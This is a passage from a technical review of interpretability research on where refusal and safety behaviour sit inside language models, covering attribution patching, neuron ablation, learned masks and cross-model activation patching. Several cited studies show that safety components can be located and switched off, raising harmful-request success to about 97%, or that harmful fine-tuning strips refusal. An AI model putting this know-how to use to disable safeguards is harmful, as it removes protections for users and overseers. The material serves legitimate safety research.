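Several studies have compared first-order estimates with actual patching. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. For the connection with the most extreme estimate, the effect rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope gave too large an estimate. When the effect is already saturated at the starting point, the slope there is too shallow and the estimate is too small.

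Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the next term in the approximation:

$$\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the slope changes, and computing the extra term takes one more backward pass. In the reported results, most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and curvature at the component itself predicted almost none of it.

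The main measure was the average error for the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, first-order estimates had errors of 7% to 69%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version of the correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on a task that involved completing sentences with the right name, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall. Errors of this size can change which components a study reports. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by patching but 27th by the first-order estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

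Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second term relative to the first as a warning sign, and recommend a closer look when the ratio exceeds 0.3. In the saturated refusal example, the ratio is about 6, so the warning correctly flags the component, but the single-step correction only raises its estimated contribution from 0.004 to 0.028, which is too little to fix the estimate. A component that triggers the warning is therefore worth testing directly. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

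Errors in the gradient estimates can also distort how importance appears to vary across layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and actual patching effects layer by layer in models that control robots. For one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For most types of instruction change, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. The same error in a study of refusal would wrongly suggest that the important layers come early.

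### From component scores to layer scores

The usual way to score a layer $\ell$ is to add up the scores of its components:

$$S_\ell = \sum_{i \in \ell} s_i$$

If the scores are signed and the components work in parallel, this sum is the first-order estimate of the effect of changing them all at once, ignoring interactions between them. If the scores are absolute values, the sum measures the total size of the components' effects on the output, regardless of direction. Suppose one layer has two components that contribute $+3$ and $-3$, and another has two that contribute $+1$ each. The signed totals are 0 and 2, so the second layer ranks higher. The absolute totals are 6 and 2, so the first layer ranks higher, although removing the whole layer might change nothing.

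Adding scores across components that feed into each other can also count the same contribution more than once. In the gated MLPs of Llama and Qwen models, two matrices called gate and up expand the hidden state, and a third, called down, compresses the result. If the score is gradient times activation, the scores for the rows of the up matrix always have the same signed total as those for the rows of the down matrix, because the same signal passes through both. Adding the scores of all three matrices therefore inflates the MLP's score relative to attention.

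Sub-modules with more components also tend to get higher totals. Dividing by the number of components corrects for this, but a few important components then barely raise the average if thousands of others are unimportant. The same component scores can therefore produce different layer rankings, depending on whether the researcher sums the signed scores, sums their absolute values or takes an average.

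### A refusal score with a usable gradient

A refusal count has no useful gradient. The model selects words one at a time, and a person or classifier then labels the whole answer. A slight change to one component usually leaves the label unchanged and only occasionally flips it. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods need a smooth substitute for the count.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses the logits for the first word of the answer. Its set $\mathcal{S}$ contains tokens that begin refusals, taken from phrases such as "I must decline" and "Unfortunately", and its set $\mathcal{H}$ contains tokens that begin compliant answers, such as "Sure". The *refusal margin* for a prompt is the highest logit in $\mathcal{S}$ minus the highest logit in $\mathcal{H}$, so it is positive when the model favours a refusing first word. The main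 text defines the margin this way, but the algorithm replaces each maximum with the average over the set. The two versions can disagree when the model strongly favours "Unfortunately" but gives every other token in $\mathcal{S}$ a low logit, because the maximum then gives a clearly positive margin but the average may not.

Both versions ignore everything after the first token. A model can open with "Sure" and then decline, or give an evasive answer that begins with neither kind of phrase. "I must decline" and "I can help" probably share their first token. The margin is especially unsuited to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, such as the Qwen pair in the transplantation study, because their first token is weak evidence of whether they will refuse.

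### An audit of neuron selectors

Eswar and colleagues tested whether such scores identify weights that affect behaviour. They score each *neuron row*, the row of a weight matrix that produces one output number. They then rank all rows across the model, set the chosen ones to zero and measure the result without retraining.

They compared seven selectors, their term for methods of ranking rows. Two of them, LRP and IG, use gradients or relevance, and a third averages those two rankings. The other four are random choice, average weight size, average activation, and a version of Wanda, the score that Si and colleagues adapted for pruning. The refusal tests left out average weight size and Wanda.

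To raise refusal, they looked for rows that push the model towards compliance on harmful prompts in particular. For 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they calculated each row's signed contribution $R_i(x)$ to the refusal margin and kept only its compliance-promoting part:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max(-R_i(x),\, 0)\right]$$

They converted $I_i$ into a rank from 0 to 1 within each layer, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and combined the ranks:

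$$\text{score}_i = \hat{I}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \hat{I}_i^{\,\text{harmless}} - \lambda\, \hat{I}_i^{\,\text{language}}$$

The last term penalises rows that matter for predicting ordinary text. A row with ranks of 0.90 on harmful prompts and 0.85 on harmless ones scores only 0.05 before this penalty, because it promotes compliance with nearly everything.

Before the edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 48.8% of the test prompts about hate. After edits to rows selected with LRP, IG or their combination, it refused between 82% and 95% of the prompts about hate and crime, and at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Selecting rows by average activation instead lowered refusal of hate prompts to 12.4%.

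The reported rates are the best of 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the share of rows set to zero. With 500 prompts per test, choosing the best of 36 equally good settings would inflate the result by at most about four percentage points, so luck cannot explain the gain. A larger concern is that the score and the evaluation may share a bias. The score is higher for first words that signal refusal, and the classifier that labels the answers is sensitive to similar wording. Eswar and colleagues note that the edited models also refused more on SORRY-Bench, a separate benchmark. But the same classifier labelled those answers, so this result shows that the effect extends to new prompts but does not rule out refusals in form only.

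Removing these rows makes the model refuse more, so they suppress refusal. The transplantation study looks for the weights that produce refusal, which could be elsewhere.

On the same model, the gate and up matrices of the MLPs contain 77.6% of the highest-ranked 1% of rows under LRP. Random selection would give 67%, because these matrices contain two thirds of all rows. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated in these matrices, which is true but only to a modest degree.

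### Why choosing the right layers is not enough

A selector might succeed merely because it picks the right layers. To test this, Eswar and colleagues built *layer-matched controls*, which set randomly chosen rows to zero, with the same number in each layer as in the LRP selection. They used three controls per type of harm.

| Type of harm | Rows set to zero | Refusal with LRP rows | Average refusal with layer-matched random rows |
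|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Selecting rows with the right distribution over layers does not produce refusal unless they are also the right rows. This limits what a search over whole blocks can find, since one layer may contain some rows that promote refusal and others that promote compliance, and the search measures only their combined effect.

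The gap does not prove that the LRP rows are specific to refusal, though, because random removal does more general damage. Randomly removing 2% of rows from the same model reduced its score on a maths benchmark to zero. Removing 10% would do even more damage, so the medical and legal controls probably refused so little because they could hardly write an answer. The LRP selection avoided such damage partly because its score penalises rows needed for ordinary language, which random selection does not do. A fairer control would choose randomly among rows that matter as little for ordinary language as the LRP rows do.

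Even with the careful selection, the gradient-based selectors raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful, from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. The LRP edit aimed at hate raised over-refusal there by 48 percentage points, but refusal of hate prompts by only 34. Over-refusal on the matched prompts therefore seems to be low because those prompts are easy to recognise as harmless.

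Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 51% to between 17% and 29% after the hate and crime edits. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, barely changed, so checking it alone would have missed the damage.

### Disagreement between gradient methods

LRP and IG both raise refusal, but they select mostly different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows under each method using intersection over union (IoU), the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in either. The IoU was 3% to 6% for every model and type of harm, compared with about 0.5% for random choice. An IoU of 5% means that each set shares about 10% of its rows with the other.

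Eswar and colleagues infer that refusal is redundant, so that many different sets of rows can produce the same change. The rows that these sets share might instead cause most of the change. Setting only the shared rows to zero would help distinguish the two explanations, but the refusal tests did not include this.

The top-scoring rows under LRP and IG are also at different depths. For hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 44% of the top LRP rows are in the last third of the layers and about 9% in the first third. With IG, 40% are in the first third and about 23% in the last. Ranking Llama's layers by these scores would therefore favour late layers with LRP and early layers with IG. In Qwen3-8B, 59% of the top LRP rows are in the first third.

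Neither method is consistently better. IG gave more refusal in nine of ten comparisons on Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, while the results on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were about even. Eswar and colleagues suggest that the better method is the one that tends to select components at the depth where the model computes refusal. They formed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

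A separate test on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B shows that it is unsafe to trust a method just because its ranking changes least with new data. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings from 8 and 128 text samples, then zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important. The unedited model's perplexity was 10.6.

| Selector | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after the removal |
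|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at identifying unimportant rows. Weight sizes do not depend on the data and average activations change little, so these rankings are stable whether or not they reflect importance. The test puts Wanda at some disadvantage, since Wanda was designed to compare individual weights that feed the same output. It also has little bearing on the pruning results of Si and colleagues, who compared Wanda scores on safe and unsafe answers.

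### Learned masks

The scores above rate every component while leaving the others unchanged. A *learned mask* instead gives each component a switch and trains all the switches together. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, use this approach to find components involved in safety. Each component $u$ has a trainable number $z_u$, which gives a switch value $m_u = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_u)$ between 0 and 1. The basic objective is to minimise

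$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x; G) \,\|\, p(y \mid x; G_m)\bigr) \right] + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

where $G$ is the full model and $G_m$ is the model with its components multiplied by the switches. The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions depart from the original ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes every open switch cost something, so that only components worth their cost stay on.

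A model can work well with thousands of switches at 0.6 but break when the researcher rounds them to 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues therefore use a *straight-through estimator*. When the model computes its output, each switch is fully on if $m_u > 0.5$ and fully off otherwise. This step has a slope of zero, which would stop training, so the method treats the slope as 1 when computing gradients. This also allows a switch that is off to turn back on. Without the estimator, removing the components identified in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the success rate of harmful requests only to 21.1%, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 28.6 points.

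For refusal, they train two masks at once. One keeps a small safety circuit $C$ that should refuse harmful requests, and the other keeps a large remainder $U$ that should answer them. The sparsity term becomes

$$\sum_u \left[ \alpha\, m_u^U m_u^C + \beta\,(1 - m_u^U) + \gamma\, m_u^C \right]$$

so that training discourages overlap, keeps $U$ large and keeps $C$ small. Switching off the 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons missing from $U$ raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. GSM8K accuracy fell by only 2.9 points and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 5.5. This is strong evidence that the model's refusals depend on these components.

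The claim that the small circuit is also sufficient is weaker. With only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons switched on, no harmful request succeeded. But garbled text would also count as safe, and Yu and colleagues report no results for this circuit on harmless prompts. These percentages also differ from those for the set they removed, so the two results involve different sets of components and do not establish that any single set is both necessary and sufficient.

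*SafeSeek* defines masks for whole layers, but its experiments use only heads and neurons. Layer-level masks are simple to add to LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights $W_\ell$ unchanged and trains a separate update $\Delta W_\ell$. Each update gets one switch:

$$W'_\ell = W_\ell + m_\ell\, \Delta W_\ell$$

Turning $m_\ell$ on gives the matrix its fine-tuned weights, and turning it off restores the original ones. The mask is therefore a trainable form of transplantation that compares all the layers at once. Alignment training affects much besides refusal, so a layer whose $m_\ell$ stays on may matter for style or for following instructions.

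### Interactions, local optima and the penalty

Training all switches together can handle combinations that defeat a forward greedy search. In the earlier three-block example, copying A and B together adds 20 refusals, copying either alone adds none, and C always adds five. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the switches, and let each open switch cost $\lambda$ refusals. Training then minimises

$$\lambda(a + b + c) - 20ab - 5c.$$

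With $\lambda = 2$ and all switches on, turning A off would lose 20 refusals and reduce the penalty by 2, so A and its partner both stay on. If training starts with all switches off, turning on A alone gains no refusals and adds a penalty of 2, so training turns on only C and misses the better pair. Starting with all switches on therefore resembles backward elimination, while starting with all switches off resembles forward selection.

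The result also depends on the penalty. With $\lambda = 6$, the penalty on C exceeds its contribution, so C drops out while A and B stay. With $\lambda = 11$, the penalty on A and B totals 22 but they add only 20, so the best solution is to close everything. Training that starts with both open still keeps them, because closing just one would lose 20 and reduce the penalty by only 11. This is a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists.

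If A and B are substitutes, the penalty pushes both switches towards off until one must stay on to preserve the refusals. Small differences in the starting values or the data determine which one stays on, just as a tie-breaking rule does in greedy search. A component can therefore be important even if the learned mask omits it.

These choices affect how to interpret the results of *SafeSeek*. In the version with both heads and neurons, the penalty for an open attention head was six times that for an open neuron, so the proportions of each in the final mask partly reflect this difference. The results also depend on which units have switches. When Yu and colleagues put switches only on neurons, removing 0.32% of them raised the success rate of harmful requests to 96.1%. With switches only on attention heads, removing 8.89% of them raised it to 60.2%. According to their appendix, each switch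 starts at about 0.55, barely above the threshold, so small early changes can close many of them. They do not report how much the selected components vary when training starts from different values.

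## Replacing activations: patching and causal tracing

Activation patching overwrites part of a model's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. Attribution patching, one of the gradient scores above, estimates the effect of this replacement without performing it. The replacement values come from a real run, so they are less likely than zeros to disrupt later layers. But an internal state contains the results of everything computed before it, so a patch at layer 15 can restore refusal even if layer 15 itself contributes nothing.

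### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their version, *causal tracing*, runs the same model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The researcher saves the hidden state at every token and layer.
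2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the words "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, the researcher corrupts the prompt again but overwrites the state at one token and one layer with the saved version. The model computes everything after that as usual.

If the model now favours "Seattle" again, the restored state was enough to bring the fact back. Researchers often report the recovered share

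$$R = \frac{M_{\text{restored}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $M$ measures the behaviour. If the correct city has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a state that raises it to 0.5 recovers 54%. In a study of refusal, the clean prompt could be a harmful request, the corrupted prompt a similar harmless one, and $M$ the refusal margin described earlier.

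Across 1,000 facts, corruption lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of these points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so those states matter only because later MLPs use them. Restoring a state in higher layers still had an effect.

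### How the set-up changes the answer

The choice of corruption can determine whether a peak appears. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16. With word swaps, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

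Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. In a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, certain attention heads copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. These heads normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. After noise, they give 26% to the correct name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring the signal that guides these heads brought back the whole effect after word replacement but only 49% of it after noise. They therefore recommend word replacement where possible.

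The choice of words also affects which components patching finds. In the same task, replacing one mention of a name revealed at most one of the three main copying heads, while changing the other names revealed all three with almost every method. A study of refusal has the same problem: if the harmful prompt mentions a bomb and the harmless one a cake, the two differ in topic as well as in harmfulness, and patching may find layers that only detect the topic.

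Some measures can miss components that work against a behaviour. In the name task, one attention head lowers the score of the correct answer. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that answer's probability to 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the probability measure missed the head. The logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the wrong one's, has no such floor and did detect it. A refusal count has the same weakness as probability, because it stays at zero when a component that suppresses refusal is copied into a base model that refuses nothing.

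Many studies restore several neighbouring layers together, which can make a weak peak look stronger. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, Zhang and Nanda found peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone. A strong result for a four-layer block does not show that any one of its layers is important, so Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers first.

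### Patching between two models

To find out what safety training changed, a researcher can run the aligned model and another model of the same architecture on the same text, and copy activations from one to the other. The run of the model that lacks the behaviour replaces the corrupted run.

Copying the aligned model's whole state after layer $\ell$ into the recipient, at every token of the prompt and the answer, replaces everything that the recipient's layers 0 to $\ell$ computed. The layers above keep their own weights. The result is the same as transplanting the aligned model's token embeddings and its layers 0 to $\ell$, so a patch at layer 15 tests 16 layers at once.

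Moving the patch up the stack adds aligned layers in order of depth. When the patch is near the top, the recipient gives almost the same answers as the aligned model. Such a sweep locates a *transition depth*, the layer by which enough of the aligned computation has taken place for the behaviour to return, but it does not measure how much that layer contributes.

In the earlier model with refusal signals at layers 9 and 20, refusal returns at layer 9 if one signal is enough, and layer 20 seems irrelevant. If the model needs both signals, refusal returns only at layer 20 and layer 9 seems irrelevant, even though both layers function the same way in either case.

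However, a sweep of a 32-layer model needs at most 32 tests, while the corresponding greedy search over single layers takes 528. If refusal only increases with depth, repeatedly halving the range finds the transition in five tests.

### Copying a block's output and copying its weights

Patching can also replace a single block's output, but this differs from copying the block's weights. Let $g_A$ be the function that the block computes with its aligned weights, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the inputs it receives in the aligned and base models. Copying the output gives the base model $g_A(x_A)$, whereas copying the weights gives it $g_A(x_B)$, because the block still receives the base model's input.

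For example, suppose safety training changed only layer 3, which now marks harmful requests, and layer 10 already turned such marks into refusals. Copying layer 10's output from the safety-trained model into the base model makes it refuse, but copying layer 10's weights does nothing because they are identical in the two models. For layer 3, copying either the output or the weights makes the base model refuse.

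In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They studied instruction following rather than refusal, and measured how far each change moved the base model's internal state towards the one linked to following an instruction. On a task that required answers in capital letters, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to MLP neurons in earlier layers, with little overlap between the two sets of components.

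Sun and colleagues propose that the early neurons produce a signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. Switching off a few of the heads found by activation patching sharply reduced performance, but copying the weights of those heads into the base model recovered little. Copying the weights of the neurons found by weight patching recovered more. When Sun and colleagues traced which neurons supplied the 20 most important heads, on average about 35% of those neurons had also been found by weight patching.

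Part of the contrast between heads and neurons may come from the method. The weight test copied all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four kinds of weight, because some models share the other two between heads. This could make heads look less important in that test.

Neither method alone shows whether changes in early and late layers depend on each other. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests this by measuring the effect of installing the fine-tuned model's late layers, once above the base model's early layers and once above the fine-tuned model's. The difference between the two effects is the interaction measure given earlier for pairs of blocks.

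### Which tokens carry the difference

Results also depend on which tokens the patch covers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 that respond differently to the same text. Copying the states of the text did not transfer the difference at any of the 12 layers tested, but copying the states of the tokens after the text transferred it from layer 12 onward. Someone who patched only the text would have concluded that no layer carried the difference.

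In the same experiments, a patched model could behave unlike either of the original models. In another model, Apertus, a patch at layer 12 moved the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored only −0.04. A large patching effect therefore does not always mean that the patch has copied a behaviour from the source model.

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) divides the model by token instead of by layer. At every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token, which the model stores in its KV cache. Later tokens use them to retrieve information from that token. Loos and Eberle copied the prompt's keys and values from a fine-tuned model into its base model, at all layers at once, and let the base model write the answer.

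One of their 12 fine-tuning tasks trained models to refuse harmless prompts. Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model made it refuse too, and copying the base model's cache into the fine-tuned model mostly removed the behaviour. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format did not transfer this way. For several behaviours, a few tokens accounted for most of the shift, especially those in the system prompt and chat template. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the last template token mainly reflects whether a model will refuse.

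A model trained to refuse everything does not have to recognise harm, so ordinary refusal may depend more on the words of the request. Models trained more heavily, with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, relied less on the cache.

### A claim about one layer

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes the most specific claim that alignment sits in one place. Chaudhury copied hidden states from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the base Llama-3.2-1B, one layer at a time. The test data were 80 pairs of answers covering helpfulness and harmlessness, each with one answer that human raters preferred and one they rejected. Patches in the middle of the 16 layers most raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

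He then used a LASSO regression to predict the gain for each pair from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. LASSO sets weak coefficients to zero, and only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, of −0.18.

This is weak evidence that layer 8 is special. States in neighbouring layers are usually similar, so their distances tend to rise and fall together, and a LASSO often keeps one of several correlated variables almost arbitrarily. With only 80 pairs, a different sample might have selected layer 7 or 9. Repeating the regression on resampled pairs would show how stable the choice is. The coefficient's sign also fits poorly with the claim, since patching helped less on pairs where the two models' layer-8 states differed more.

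The reported lack of effect in late layers is also a problem. If the patch covered every token, copying the state after the last layer should make the base model's output almost identical to the aligned model's, so the effect there should equal the full difference between the two models. If that difference is small, a large effect at layer 8 must come from the mismatch between aligned lower layers and base upper layers, as in the Apertus example. If the patch covered only some tokens, the peak may reflect which tokens were patched.

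The experiment also does not measure refusal. A preferred answer may simply be more helpful, and the two models differ in all of their instruction tuning. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one model family and part of one dataset.

### Transition depths in six models

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger patching evidence on refusal. Lee and colleagues paired each of six aligned models with copies that had lost their refusal behaviour through harmful fine-tuning. They ran both models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the compromised model's whole state with the aligned model's, for the prompt and every word of the answer. They then counted the fluent answers that explicitly refused, across 40 harmful prompts.

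They define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer at which refusal reaches half the level obtained by patching the last layer. The table gives averages over three compromised copies of each model.

| Aligned model | Layers in model | Average transition layer | Share of the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 16 | 50% |
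| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 65% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 39 | 81% |

Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. In a separate set of Llama runs with 100 prompts, the refusal rate was 0% to 5% after a patch at layer 12, 77% to 91% at layer 15 and 90% to 93% at layer 18. The jump between layers 12 and 15 is far larger than chance would explain. Setting the threshold at a quarter or three quarters of the maximum instead of half gave the same layer in all three copies.

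The exact layer is less certain, because the sweep behind the table tested only eight layers per model, three to five layers apart. In the separate Llama runs, refusal could have returned at layer 13, 14 or 15. Across other compromised copies of Llama, the average transition ranged from 38% to 56% of the way through the layers, so the depth depends on the compromised copy as well as the aligned model.

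The Llama step also suggests that layers 8 to 11 produce few refusals by themselves. A patch at layer 12 supplies the aligned versions of those layers and all layers below them, yet the model refused at most 5% of prompts. This is consistent with the greedy searches by Zong and colleagues, in which those layers also produced few refusals alone. The upper layers of the compromised copies may also suppress refusals in a way that an ordinary base model's layers do not.

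### Using another prompt's state

Patching in a state from another model might disrupt the model receiving it enough to trigger a generic refusal, whatever the state contains. To check this, Lee and colleagues patched Llama with the aligned model's state from a different prompt. The table shows the range of refusal rates across three compromised copies.

| Source of the copied state | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
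|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same harmful prompt | 0% | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful prompt | 0% | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| A harmless prompt | 0–3% | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

States from harmless prompts almost never caused refusal, which rules out disruption as the main explanation. At layers 18 and 23, a state from another harmful prompt worked about half as often as the correct one, so it still mattered whether the state matched the request. By layer 27, a state from any harmful prompt was enough, which suggests that the state there already contains a general instruction to refuse. Lee and colleagues ran this control only on Llama.

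They also tried copying only the main direction in which the two models' states differed, rather than the whole state. In one compromised copy of OLMo-2-13B, this restored refusal on every prompt at layer 22, just as the full patch did. In one copy of Llama, it restored refusal on 3% of prompts at layer 26, compared with 95% for the full patch. Whole-state patching shows the same kind of step in both models, even though the representation of refusal seems to be much simpler in the OLMo copy than in the Llama copy.

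### Locating a behaviour and changing it

Freezing the located layers did not reliably preserve refusal under harmful fine-tuning, so a clear transition depth is not enough to tell a developer which layers to protect. Patching shows only that the aligned computation up to a given depth is enough to restore refusal in a particular compromised model. Changes in later layers can still remove refusal when the earlier layers are intact.

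The transition depth does not consistently mark where the aligned model finishes producing its refusal signal either. Lee and colleagues used ablation to find the last layer that adds to the refusal direction in four aligned models. That layer was above the transition depth in two models and below it in the other two.

Hase and colleagues found an example of the same gap, a weak relationship between tracing a fact and editing it. At layer 6 of GPT-J, the usual layer to edit, the tracing effect and edit success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

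One reason could be that the main editing method nearly always worked, with average scores above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, where layer choice explained less of the variation. Adding the tracing result never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model recall a fact from a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing.

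Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Meng and colleagues had already proposed that any of the middle MLP layers could store a fact equally well. If so, tracing can correctly find the layers that a model uses without finding the only or best place to change it.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies that the usefulness of localisation depends on the method. It distinguishes components that retrieve a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the answer-producing components. Editing these can suppress the fact in one question format but leave it available in another, and retraining can undo the edits. Edits to the components that retrieve the fact were more robust.

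This reply changes both the localisation method and the standard of success. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the original prompt, although they obtained similar results with paraphrases. *Mechanistic Unlearning* also tests whether the old fact can return. An equivalent test for refusal would edit layers chosen by patching, by weight transplantation and at random, then compare how well each edit holds up on reworded requests and after further training.

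## Repeating the search on other datasets and models

A search run on one set of harmful prompts can only show which blocks matter for those prompts. If refusal has a fixed location in a model, a search with other harmful prompts should find the same blocks. Freezing or repairing safety layers depends on this consistency, because nobody knows in advance which harmful requests the model will receive.

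### How well the greedy orders agree

Zong and colleagues ran their greedy search on three benchmarks for each pair of models. Two of the resulting orders can be compared by checking, for every pair of blocks, whether the same block comes first in both. Random orders would differ on half of the pairs on average. The counts below leave out Block 3, which came first in every search. The paper does not report these counts, but they follow from its published orders.

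| Benchmarks compared | Qwen: pairs in opposite order, out of 15 | Llama: pairs in opposite order, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt and AdvBench | 6 | 4 |
| SGXSTest and AdvBench | 7 | 4 |
| TwinPrompt and SGXSTest | 9 | 8 |
| Average for random orders | 7.5 | 10.5 |

In the Qwen pair, the three orders agree no better than chance after the first block. Block 2, for example, comes third on TwinPrompt and last on SGXSTest. The order from the larger 100-prompt set agrees slightly better with these three, reversing 3 of the 15 block pairs relative to TwinPrompt, 5 relative to AdvBench and 6 relative to SGXSTest.

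The Llama orders are more consistent. Three random orders would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. Blocks 2, 4 and 5 are always among the first five, and Blocks 6 and 8 are always among the last three. Blocks 6 and 8 may not be the least important, though, because a forward search will add a block late on every benchmark if that block works only in combination with others, as Block 6 seems to.

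The disagreement in the Qwen pair could reflect real differences between the benchmarks or random variation in the answers. Many choices in these searches depended on one or two refusals, so a second search on the same prompts might also give a different order. Zong and colleagues don't report repeating a search on the same prompts.

### Transfer to OR-Bench

Zong and colleagues also tested whether the choice of benchmark affects over-refusal on new prompts. They added blocks in each of the three orders and ran every hybrid on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. These are the numbers of prompts that the Qwen hybrids wrongly refused.

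| Source of the order | 1 block | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The AdvBench order has 20 over-refusals in total and the SGXSTest order has 8. At one, two and seven blocks, the two orders contain the same blocks, so the hybrids are identical, yet those three columns account for 5 of the 12 extra over-refusals. In the other four columns, the AdvBench order has 11 over-refusals in 120 answers and the SGXSTest order has 4. This difference is just under two standard errors if the answers are independent, but they are not, because the same 30 prompts recur in every column. In the Llama pair, the three orders never differ by more than one over-refusal.

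Zong and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off, in which an order that transfers more refusal also brings more over-refusal. This would happen if copied blocks strengthened a general refusal signal. Suppose a hybrid refuses when the signal reaches 6, and each copied block adds 2 units for a harmful prompt and 1 unit for a harmless prompt that resembles it. With three copied blocks, the signals are 6 and 3, so the hybrid refuses only the harmful prompt. With six, the signals are 12 and 6, so it refuses both.

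The explanation is plausible, but the data do not show that the AdvBench order transfers more refusal. Zong and colleagues scored each order on the benchmark that produced it, and AdvBench prompts seem easier to refuse. The full MLP hybrid, which is the same for every order, refused 27 of 30 prompts on AdvBench and 17 of 30 on SGXSTest. A fair test would score all three orders on the same harmful prompts.

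### Four methods on ten datasets

The broadest test of whether safety regions depend on the dataset comes from Li, Su and colleagues. They argue that a real safety region should be a property of the model's weights, so a method should find the same region whichever safety dataset it uses. They tested four published methods:

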